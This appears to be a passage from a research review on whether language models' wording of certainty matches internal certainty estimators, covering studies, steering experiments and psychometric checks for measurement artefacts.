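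The best-supported result about direction is still that QwQ understates its certainty. Its average decisiveness was below its internal certainty in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and estimator, and in the exception, SuperGPQA under DeepConf, the two differed by 0.008. However, many of its steps restate the question or carry out routine arithmetic, which could raise all three internal scores without making the model more certain of its answer. The result therefore does not establish that QwQ expresses too little certainty.

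### One trace, three gaps

An example from LegalBench shows the disagreement on a fixed text. QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled a prior holding, and it correctly answered no. The sentence said that a person who has not yet had occasion to use a power of attorney has not thereby declined to serve. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it was uncertain because it lacked details of the earlier case, then reconsidered with a "Wait", and ended with a fairly settled explanation. The trace had an average decisiveness of 0.565.

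| Estimator | Internal certainty | Certainty minus decisiveness | Average gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.676 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| RCC | 0.726 | 0.161 | 0.253 |
| Sampling | 0.880 | 0.315 | 0.385 |

All three estimators show the text understating the model's certainty, but the average gap is three times as large under sampling as under DeepConf. Gani and colleagues suggest that the reasoning was stable under resampling although its language was cautious. That is plausible, and it illustrates the problem of stable doubt. The model was given a sentence without the earlier case, so hesitating was sensible, and it would probably do so again when resampled. A high sampling score for those steps therefore doesn't mean the model was sure that the sentence overruled nothing.

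For RCC and sampling, the average gap per step is noticeably larger than the difference between the averages. So some steps must have sounded more certain than their internal scores indicated, even though the trace as a whole sounded less certain. A study that reported only whole-trace averages would miss this.

### Prompts that change little under any measure

Some conclusions hold under all three estimators. *MetaFaith* had raised faithfulness scores in ordinary models by telling the models they were highly aware of their own uncertainty. Gani and colleagues tried two similar interventions. In one, they asked the model to express its confidence in its reasoning trace according to its own perception. In the other, they added a system prompt listing hedges with a probability for each, such as 0.87 for "highly likely".

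Averaged over both models and all five datasets, neither intervention changed cMFG\* by more than 0.003 under any estimator. This is good evidence that the prompts failed for these two models. The result holds under every estimator partly because the prompts hardly changed how decisive QwQ's text sounded. Its average decisiveness never changed by more than 0.017 on any dataset.

Some effects were larger than the average suggests. With the system prompt, the decisiveness of DeepSeek's text on LegalBench rose clearly, from 0.666 to 0.754, and cMFG\* fell by between 0.015 and 0.033 on all three estimators. Faithfulness could also improve in single traces. On a MuSR question about where a photographer's assistant would look for a lens, DeepSeek first gave a wrong answer in hesitant language, with a decisiveness of 0.427 and a sampling score of 0.927. With the system prompt, it answered correctly,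 with a decisiveness of 0.750 and a sampling score of 0.725, and faithfulness rose from 0.50 to 0.80. But the prompt also changed the reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to wording alone.

### Reasoning training under two measures

The researchers tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two instruction-tuned models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on long reasoning traces in mathematics and science. Each cell in the table gives the instruction-tuned model's score first, then the reasoning version's score.

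| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | cMFG\* under RCC | cMFG\* under DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.82 → 0.69 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

Faithfulness fell in all eight comparisons. The reasoning versions wrote far more hesitation and self-correction, but their internal scores changed much less. For Qwen on SuperGPQA, the two estimates of certainty moved in opposite directions (RCC rose by 0.01 and DeepConf fell by 0.09), but decisiveness dropped so much that faithfulness fell with either one.

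There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the study doesn't report sampling results for these models, and sampling was the estimator that most often disagreed with the other two. Second, the researchers scored only the reasoning block for models that had a separate one, but the whole output for the others. A reasoning trace is closer to a draft than an ordinary model's worked solution, which is written for a reader. This difference affects the decisiveness ratings because one of the examples given to the rater was a pair of questions with a score of 0.011, so a model that checks its work by asking itself questions will be rated very uncertain. The result shows that reasoning training made the drafts less faithful by these measures, but the final answers that users read could be as decisive as before.

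The study bases its conclusions about distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, on DeepConf alone. With this measure, DeepSeek-R1-8B had a cMFG\* of 0.785 on HLE, compared with 0.546 for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base. Gani and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low cMFG\* to its very high DeepConf scores and less decisive wording. A larger divisor would lower the DeepConf scores and could remove much of the difference between the models, so this finding should also be tested with other estimators, as the researchers did elsewhere.

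### How independent are the three measures?

The three estimators are not fully independent. RCC uses activations to decide which tokens count, but it averages token probabilities, as DeepConf does. When these two agree with each other but not with sampling, as in the ranking of DeepSeek and QwQ, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods. The study also leaves out a major family of estimators, probes trained to recognise uncertainty or correctness.

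All three comparisons also use the same decisiveness ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human ratings less closely on longer texts, where the Pearson correlation was 0.629, than on short ones. Steps in a reasoning trace differ from the texts in both tests because they vary in length and often contain fragments, calculations and questions. Random rating errors would weaken the correlation with every estimator, so they are unlikely to explain why it is 0.631 with one and 0.104 with another. The disagreement between estimators is therefore better supported than any single estimate of faithfulness.

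### Tests in other settings

Most research still relies on one measure. For example, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets and measured certainty only by agreement among samples. They found that the average certainty behind a phrase such as "I think" varies between datasets. The models may well use such phrases inconsistently, but the study can't show whether the variation would be as large if certainty were measured by token probabilities.

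Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, reached the same main conclusion with two measures of internal certainty. They preregistered their hypotheses and tested five Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics, comparing stated confidence with agreement among ten samples and with a probe on the model's activations. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with both, and its pooled correlation with the probe was 0.086. Both measures therefore support the claim that these models' stated confidence is a poor indicator of their internal certainty. They support it less strongly than two independent measures would, because the researchers had trained the probe to predict whether the samples would disagree.

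In the same data, the pooled correlation rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set. Suppose a model gets 70% of one set right and 10% of another. Calibration moves both stated confidence and probe scores towards 0.7 in the first set and 0.1 in the second. The two scores then correlate strongly across the pooled answers, even if they are unrelated within each set. The researchers attribute most of the increase to such differences in difficulty, so 0.83 is not evidence that the models report their certainty well.

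The models' apparent tendency to understate their certainty disappeared when the researchers changed the formula. Counting any score above 0.5 as high, they found 90 answers with low stated confidence and high agreement, and only 9 with the reverse. This ratio of ten to one came mostly from the cutoff. Calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded 0.5, so hardly any answer could count as overstated, and when the researchers subtracted one score from the other instead, the average difference was −0.006. That average doesn't prove that the models were faithful, because calibration fits scores to the same answer key, which makes an average near zero likely.

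Changing the measure of expressed certainty also had a large effect. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points. The Spearman correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and choices, and −0.069 between numbers and choices. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given such a number. Since these measures barely correlate with one another, a weak correlation with internal certainty would not be surprising.

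Two other comparisons partly agree on the effects of instruction tuning. Using option probabilities, Zhang and colleagues found a small, statistically uncertain advantage for tuned models. Tuned models also had an advantage when semantic entropy was the measure, with the tuned version showing the higher correlation with stated confidence in 18 of 20 pairs. But the two comparisons used different tasks, and the random example scores in the prompts may have put the base models at a disadvantage.

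Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally made both option probabilities and sample agreement worse calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tuning made stated percentages and hedges better calibrated. It therefore had opposite effects on the calibration of internal and expressed certainty, whichever internal measure they used. But they compared each score only with correctness, not with the other scores, so we can't tell whether tuning widened or narrowed the gap between expressed and internal certainty.

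## Is there one internal certainty to be measured?

Two estimators that disagree about a model's certainty in an answer might both be right, depending on what there is to measure. The model might have a single state of certainty that every estimator measures imperfectly, or it might have several signals that can differ. "Internal certainty" might also be just a convenient name for whatever behaviour a study tries to predict.

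### One state, read imperfectly

On the one-state view, the model represents how well supported an answer is and uses that representation when it chooses words, hedges or declines to answer. Each estimator adds its own errors, such as sampling noise or the effect of an answer's wording. Researchers can correct for errors with known causes, and the corrected scores should converge. If they still disagree, at least one estimator is wrong, and combining several should give a better estimate.

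Some results are what one would expect if a model had a single internal certainty that different methods measure on different scales. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the model's stated confidence had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758) but different calibration errors (0.044 and 0.093). This is weak evidence for a single certainty, because two scores can have equal AUROCs and still rank the answers very differently.

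In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who call a model 75% confident generally mean literally that it has a credence, a mental state that helps explain what the model does. They find it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts which statements are true shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the same result could arise if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Keeling and Street also doubt the measurements. Sampling at a temperature of 1 from the full distribution avoids distortions introduced by the researcher, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies match a credence.

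### Several signals

A person can fail to recall a name and still recognise a suggested name as wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses this analogy to distinguish two kinds of system. In a first-order system, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a second-order system, a partly independent process evaluates the finished answer, and its result can conflict with the choice.

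If models are second-order systems, a model could answer "Sydney" in nearly every sample and still give that answer a low P(True), and both scores would be accurate. Their average would describe neither signal. The model's wording could be faithful to one signal and unfaithful to the other, so a study would have to specify which signal it compared with the text.

### A name for what a study predicts

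Researchers can also use certainty to describe a model's behaviour, without claiming that it is an inner state. Economists often treat a person's credences as a summary of their choices. "80% certain" could likewise mean only that the model would repeat its answer in 80% of samples, or that it would abstain under given conditions. On this view, estimators that predict different behaviours need not agree.

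Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, come close to this view. They define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictive state. They hold that it has no ground truth, and judge each score against a target that does, such as correctness. They also explain how measurements of the same computation can differ. An estimator can use the updates made by parts of the network, the resulting activations, the token probabilities or the distribution over meanings, and each step in this sequence discards information. In one of their examples, the sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong answer, while the activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

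Keeling and Street object that the shorthand reading doesn't fit researchers' aims. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This is good evidence of what researchers intend, but a study can define its terms differently if it accepts a weaker conclusion. If a model's text sounds more certain than the agreement among its samples justifies, a study using the shorthand reading can conclude that the wording is a poor guide to what the model would say next time, but not that the model misreports an inner state.

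*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats this question as partly empirical. It proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and acknowledges that models may have no representations that meet them.

### An experiment on abstaining

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use confidence to decide when to answer. Four models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. The researchers recorded two measures of confidence:

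- Calibrated confidence is the probability of the chosen option after dividing the logits by a constant, which the researchers fitted on 1,000 other questions.
- Verbal confidence comes from a separate prompt that showed the model its own answer and asked for one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The models then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its calibrated confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. In all four models, adding verbal confidence improved the prediction further, although verbal confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two confidence measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. These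 results are good evidence that verbal confidence carries information about a model's behaviour that option probabilities lack.

The study included two interventions. The first, activation steering, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. To make the vector for Gemma 3 27B, the researchers averaged its activations on 25 questions where the best option was much more probable than abstaining, then subtracted its average activations on 25 questions where this margin was small. Gemma abstained on 7.0% of new questions when they added the vector at full strength and on 66.5% when they subtracted it. In the second intervention, they told the models to abstain below a given level of confidence. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but GPT-4o was very cautious. When told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it still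 abstained about half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%.

The steering result is only limited evidence for a common state. The vector contrasts questions by how strongly the model favors the best option over abstaining, so it may partly encode a preference for abstaining. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real options. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the outcome it is supposed to explain. The steering results also cover only option probabilities and abstention, so they don't show whether the same intervention would change verbal confidence.

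### One rich representation or two signals?

To look for a common source of verbal and calibrated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The probes explained up to 0.39 of the variance in verbal confidence and 0.58 of the variance in calibrated confidence. Adding the activations to calibrated confidence explained another 0.27 of the variance in verbal confidence, and adding them to verbal confidence explained another 0.45 of the variance in calibrated confidence. Adding either confidence measure to the activations explained at most another 0.003. Probes at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost nothing.

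The researchers infer that the activations contain a richer representation of confidence and that each measure captures part of it, because activations at one place in the network predict both measures and each measure appears to lose information that the activations retain. The near-zero result at the end of the question suggests that the probes weren't just detecting difficult subjects.

Two separate signals would explain the data as well as one would. The activations at one token are thousands of numbers, so they could hold one signal related to option probabilities and another related to self-evaluation, and a probe could read either. It is also unsurprising that calibrated confidence adds nothing, because the model computes the option probabilities from the activations at that same token.

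A simple calculation counts against the strictest one-state view. Suppose the activations held a single number that represented certainty, and each measure was that number plus independent noise. The correlation between the measures would then be

√(0.39 × 0.58) ≈ 0.48

The reported figures imply a lower correlation of about 0.35, because calibrated confidence alone must explain about 0.39 − 0.27 = 0.12 of the variance in verbal confidence. The probes must therefore have found something that affects one measure more than the other. This could be a second kind of certainty, but it could also be something like a habit of favouring option 1, which would change the option probabilities without making the model any surer. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with a second-order system but do not "uniquely establish" one.

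### Confidence computed before anyone asks

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B computes much of its stated confidence while processing its answer, rather than making it up when asked. They focused on the activations at the line break immediately after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so these activations cannot depend on a later request for a confidence rating.

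Steering at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, while steering at the next token did nothing. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a different question lowered stated confidence if the model had been confident about its original answer and unsure about the other one. Swapping activations between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect. In a test with a short prompt, blocking the final token before the rating from using information from the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more often than in a control test. Blocking information from the line break changed it about 21% of the time. Stated confidence therefore seems to rely on a summary the model has already stored, though other routes probably contribute.

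This stored summary contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model generates the first word of its answer, had no effect on stated confidence. In the abstention experiment, steering at the corresponding token strongly affected whether the model answered. This contrast suggests that different signals drive the two behaviours, but the tasks and steering vectors also differed.

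The error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues found a similar separation. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and then judged whether each answer was correct. Among its wrong answers, token probabilities couldn't predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe at the line break did best (0.96). Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors because the answer it chose is always the one it favours most. The measured difference is more persuasive than this argument, which is too strong. The most probable answer can still have a probability of only 0.2, which would be a good reason to reject it.

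The study found a difference between stated confidence and one logit-based estimator, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which depends on wording. The researchers did not compare stated confidence with agreement by meaning, which might have predicted the rejections better. The study therefore supports a distinction between self-evaluation and the probability of a string, but not necessarily between self-evaluation and how strongly the model favours an answer.

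Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared how uncertain a model's answers sounded with the semantic entropy of its sampled answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals may explain much of the low correlation on PopQA, which makes it weaker evidence for separate signals than it appears. The model declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA. When every sampled answer is "I don't know", the answers sound very uncertain but their entropy is zero.

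### What orthogonal directions show

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar compare two probes. One predicts how often a model answers a question correctly, and the other predicts the confidence it states. The two probes' weights point in nearly perpendicular directions, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

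A cosine below 0.04 is weak evidence for this, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The directions are therefore hardly more aligned than chance would make them.

Orthogonal directions can also give correlated scores. The covariance between the scores of two probes with weights *w* and *v* is

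*w*ᵀΣ*v*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose a model had just two activations, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 across questions. One probe reads only the first and the other reads only the second. Their directions are exactly perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8. Both activations could be noisy copies of one state.

Miao and Ungar report stronger evidence in an appendix. They found ten directions that together predicted accuracy and ten that together predicted stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions from the activations left the stated-confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the stated-confidence directions reduced that power to about zero. If stated confidence were the same signal as accuracy, removing the accuracy directions should have reduced the probe's explanatory power much more.

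But accuracy isn't internal certainty. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of 50 attempts that matched the answer key, so a model that repeats the same false answer scores zero, however strongly it favours that answer. Miao and Ungar report that stated confidence is largely detached from accuracy in these models, and probes trained on two barely related targets should find different directions. The orthogonality therefore shows where stated confidence and accuracy differ inside the network, but not that stated confidence is separate from sample agreement or token probabilities.

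The angle also depends on the task. The accuracy probe used activations from a prompt that asked the model to solve the problem, while the stated-confidence probe used a prompt that asked it to rate its chances without solving it. Miao and Ungar also calculated both directions from a single prompt by subtracting average activations for low scores from those for high scores. The cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances and −0.63 when it gave a rating and then solved the problem. These tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar separation in the larger Gemma 3 27B, where the directions for correctness and for the decision to answer or abstain had a cosine of −0.01.

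### Could one intervention move every estimator?

Steering experiments come closest to testing the views against each other, but their results conflict. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a direction in Qwen3's activations and showed that moving them along it changed the model's stated confidence, how often it backtracked and how it explained its answers to coding problems. It also made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked whether a partly finished mathematics solution would succeed, and less likely to say "yes" when the researchers reversed the question, so the effect wasn't just a bias towards that word. This supports the view that a common state influences several behaviours.

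By contrast, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a direction associated with committing to an answer could not steer stated confidence. Upward steering seemed to be a partial exception, since the commitment direction did almost as well as one built for stated confidence. The study attributes this to the rating scale, which stopped at 9 and left little room to raise ratings that were already high.

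The number of signals could also depend on training. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but stayed near chance when he shuffled the training targets. His preregistered version had failed because it left out nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the successful result needs replication. It suggests that training can connect a model's stated confidence to information already available from sampling, but doesn't show that the two shared a source before training.

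A decisive experiment would take a direction found with one estimator, such as sample agreement, steer the model along it by increasing amounts on new questions, and measure sequence probability, agreement, P(True) and stated confidence for the same answers. If the model has a single internal certainty, all four measures should rise and fall together, each on its own scale. If it has several separate signals, steering along one direction could change agreement without changing stated confidence, and steering along another could change stated confidence without changing agreement.

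If an intervention moved all four measures together, that would be evidence of a single internal certainty only if the question, the answer, the available evidence and the prompts stayed the same. Adding a passage that contains the answer would probably move all four, but only because the model had learned something relevant to each. The prompts matter because Zhang and colleagues found that merely asking base models for a confidence score slightly changed their option probabilities. Sequence probability and sample agreement come from the same distribution, so they should usually move together whether or not there is a single internal certainty. It is more informative to compare agreement with the two measures that ask the model to evaluate its answer.

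Neither result would refute the shorthand view, which makes no prediction about the network's internal structure. But if one narrow intervention changed every estimator's output across many models and tasks, a common state would be the simplest explanation. If each estimator needed its own intervention, anyone claiming that text misrepresents "the model's internal certainty" would have to specify which signal they meant.

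## How can a study tell a real mismatch from a measurement artefact?

A measurement artefact is a pattern caused by the way something is measured rather than by the thing itself. Random error, incompatible scales or scores that hardly vary can make a perfectly faithful model look unfaithful. Two estimators can also seem to confirm each other only because they contain the same information. Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, and several of their checks apply to language models with little change.

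### Random error weakens correlations

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that isn't random error. It runs from 0, when the score is all noise, to 1, when there is none. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Measurement noise weakens the observed correlation between two variables, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose expressed and internal certainty have a true correlation of 0.6, but the internal score has a reliability of 0.3 and the decisiveness ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The expected correlation is then 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.25. A researcher who ignored the noise could report that the model's wording has little to do with its certainty.

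A reliability of 0.3 is realistic. If true agreement averages 0.7 across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.13, a score based on five samples has a reliability of about 0.30. Using 18 samples would double the reliability and raise the expected correlation to 0.36.

A study can check for a measurement artefact by measuring everything twice. For a sampling-based estimator, the researcher draws two separate sets of samples for each question, scores both against the same answer, and correlates the results. For decisiveness, a different person or judging model should rate the same texts the second time, because a single judging model run twice may repeat its mistakes and so appear reliable. Repeating a token-probability measurement has the same problem, since a fixed prompt gives nearly the same values every time. The researcher can instead reorder the answer options or reword the instruction,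 which shouldn't change the model's certainty much.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies this kind of check to a related question, whether models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. The researchers repeatedly split the human ratings of each model into random halves to estimate how reliable the ratings were, then reported correlations corrected for attenuation.

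The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. In the example, this turns 0.25 back into 0.6, but it also widens the 95% confidence interval. With 200 answers, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.38 before the correction and from 0.28 to 0.90 after it, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The correction is therefore better for judging whether noise could explain a weak correlation than for estimating the true correlation.

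For example, Zhang and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.135 between stated confidence and option probabilities. Option probabilities contain no sampling noise, so if the true correlation were 0.6, the stated scores would need a reliability of only about 0.05 to produce this result. About 95% of their variance would have to be random error, so random error alone is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

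The formula fails when the two scores share errors. In their free-text tests, Zhang and colleagues calculated semantic entropy and average stated confidence from the same five responses. If those five happened to include an odd answer with low stated confidence, both scores would show more uncertainty. Shared errors can strengthen a correlation instead of weakening it.

### Noise creates gaps

In the earlier example with ten samples per question and a true agreement of 0.7, noise alone gave a perfectly faithful model a mean gap of about 0.11. A study can find out how large a gap noise would produce in its own data by simulating a faithful model:

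1. Treat the decisiveness of each answer as the model's true agreement on that answer.
2. Draw as many simulated samples per question as the study used.
3. Calculate the mean gap with the study's own formula.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times to see how much the result varies.

With 500 questions, all at 0.7, about 95% of the simulated mean gaps would fall between 0.104 and 0.120. An observed gap of 0.115 would be consistent with perfect faithfulness, but a gap of 0.17 would not.

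Subtracting the simulated gap from the observed one can underestimate the true gap. Suppose decisiveness is 0.85 on every answer and true agreement is 0.70, so the true gap is 0.15. The measured gap averages only 0.17, because noise increases the gap on some answers and reduces it on others. Subtracting the simulated 0.11 would leave 0.06. A better approach is to simulate models with different true gaps and see which of them produce the observed result.

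The simulation should also include errors in the decisiveness ratings. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean gap for the faithful model rises from 0.11 to about 0.14.

cMFG makes noise look much worse, because it gives every bin of measured certainty equal weight. Suppose a faithful model answers 1,000 questions, again with a true agreement of 0.7 on each. Its average faithfulness is 0.89. But about one answer will have a measured agreement of only 0.2 by chance, and about nine will have 0.3. These few answers get bins of their own, which count as much as the bins with hundreds of answers near 0.7. If each value from 0.2 to 1.0 fills one bin, cMFG is only 0.77. A study therefore has to compare its cMFG with what a simulated faithful model would score, not with 1.

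A second simulation shows what the score would be if wording and certainty were unrelated. The researcher shuffles the decisiveness ratings among the answers, within each model and question set, and recalculates the score. Suppose the observed cMFG is 0.62, the shuffled ratings give 0.60, and the simulated faithful model gets 0.78. The observed score is then only about a tenth of the way from the shuffled score to the faithful one, which 0.62 alone doesn't show.

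### Different scales create gaps

A certainty score of 0.65 and a decisiveness score of 0.65 may not mean the same thing, even though both scales run from 0 to 1. Gani and colleagues acknowledge that their rescaling of DeepConf may compress scores at the upper end, which would hide differences among the answers with the highest certainty. Comparing ranks avoids much of the problem but can't show whether a model overstates its certainty, because that requires both scores to be in a common unit.

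One suitable unit is the share of samples that would give the same answer if a very large number were drawn. To convert an estimator's scores to this unit, the researcher draws perhaps 200 samples for each question in a separate set and fits a rising curve from score to share. In the Canberra example, the model's sequence probability for "Canberra" was 0.40, although 65% of its samples would name that city. If the curve maps 0.40 to 65%, a decisiveness of 0.70 would overstate the model's certainty by about 0.05, not by the 0.30 obtained from the raw sequence probability.

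A study has to fit the curve on separate questions from the ones it tests, or the curve will also fit the random errors in the test data. Fitting the curve to the answer key would estimate accuracy instead of certainty. Fitting it to the decisiveness ratings would be worse, because a model that overstated its certainty by 0.30 on every answer would then look perfectly faithful.

The certainty that an answer expresses can't be measured exactly either. Terranova and colleagues asked ten people for each of seven languages to give a lower and an upper limit for how likely an AI system seemed to consider its answer correct. For English texts, the limits averaged 0.39 and 0.61, a difference of 0.23 when calculated before rounding. A gap of 0.05 between internal and expressed certainty on one answer could therefore easily lie within the range a reader would accept.

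Readers of different languages also interpreted hedges differently. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least certain expressions, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most certain ones. If a study used one set of values for all seven languages, it could report differences in faithfulness that came from converting hedges to numbers. Using ratings from speakers of each language would avoid this, and reporting how widely those ratings vary would show which gaps are too small to interpret.

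### Bunched scores hide relationships

The correlation between internal and expressed certainty depends on how much the scores vary, so it can fall even when the model expresses certainty in the same way. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across a wide range of questions. If a researcher then tests only easy questions, where internal certainty varies a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.24, assuming a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout.

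A model's stated confidence often takes very few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight values when labelling the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2. More than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly.

Differences in the spread of scores can also look like differences between models. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker correlation between stated and internal confidence for Qwen3 than for Qwen2.5. They linked such changes between versions to the spread of the scores. Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, the mean and spread of the scores predicted the results more consistently than the model's family, version or size.

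A study should therefore publish the distribution of both scores. Counting the different values is useful but can mislead when most of them are rare. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also reports the exponential of the distribution's entropy, which serves as an effective number of values. Three equally common values give 3, while one dominant value and two rare ones give a number close to 1. After one kind of reinforcement learning, a Qwen3-8B model used an average of about 19 different confidence values on general reasoning tests, but the effective number was 7.

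Bunching means different things for the two scores. If the internal scores vary widely but the model states 95% every time, the lack of variation is itself a mismatch, because the stated confidence doesn't reflect the differences in internal certainty. If the internal scores are all close to 1, there is little variation to reflect, so a weak correlation isn't evidence of unfaithfulness. The study then needs questions on which the model is less certain. To avoid selecting answers that scored low by chance, the researchers can choose these questions with one set of samples and measure certainty with another.

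It is also possible to get a finer score from a stated number. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ 10*d* · *P*(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* · *P*(units digit = *d*)

Suppose a model writes "95" but gives the tens digit a probability of 0.6 of being 9, 0.3 of being 8 and 0.1 of being 7. The units digit has a probability of 0.8 of being 5 and 0.2 of being 0. The probability-weighted score is 85 + 4 = 89. On SST-2, this method increased the number of different values from 8 to 630. The new scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the stated ones across four datasets, so they mostly preserved the original order. They are also partly logit-based, which matters if the researcher compares them with another logit-based estimator.

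### Shared methods inflate agreement

Two estimators can agree because they both measure certainty or because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart in psychological testing. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods are very different (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

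In one of their examples, the traits included schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty. Classmates' ratings of these two traits had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child more than courtesy in particular.

The same problem could affect estimates of a model's certainty. The table gives invented correlations for two properties, the model's certainty and the ease of the question, each measured by sampling and by a probe. Sampling measures certainty as the agreement among the model's own answers, and ease as the share of correct answers from several other models. One probe learns to predict the agreement, and another the other models' success. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

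| | Certainty, sampling | Ease, sampling | Certainty, probe | Ease, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, sampling | (0.80) | | | |
| Ease, sampling | 0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| Certainty, probe | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Ease, probe | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

The first of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements is that different measures of the same property should correlate well above zero. Here the correlations are 0.50 for certainty and 0.60 for ease. The second is that these correlations should exceed those between measures that share neither property nor method, which are 0.30 and 0.35.

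The correlations in the table don't meet the next requirement, that measures of the same property should agree more than measures of different properties that use the same method. The two probes measure different properties but correlate at 0.75, while the certainty probe correlates at only 0.50 with sampled certainty. Much of the certainty probe's score must reflect something the probes have in common, perhaps the subject of the question. A researcher who used only probes would see a reliability of 0.90 and might conclude that the certainty score was excellent. The last requirement is that the properties should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used, which takes at least three properties to test.

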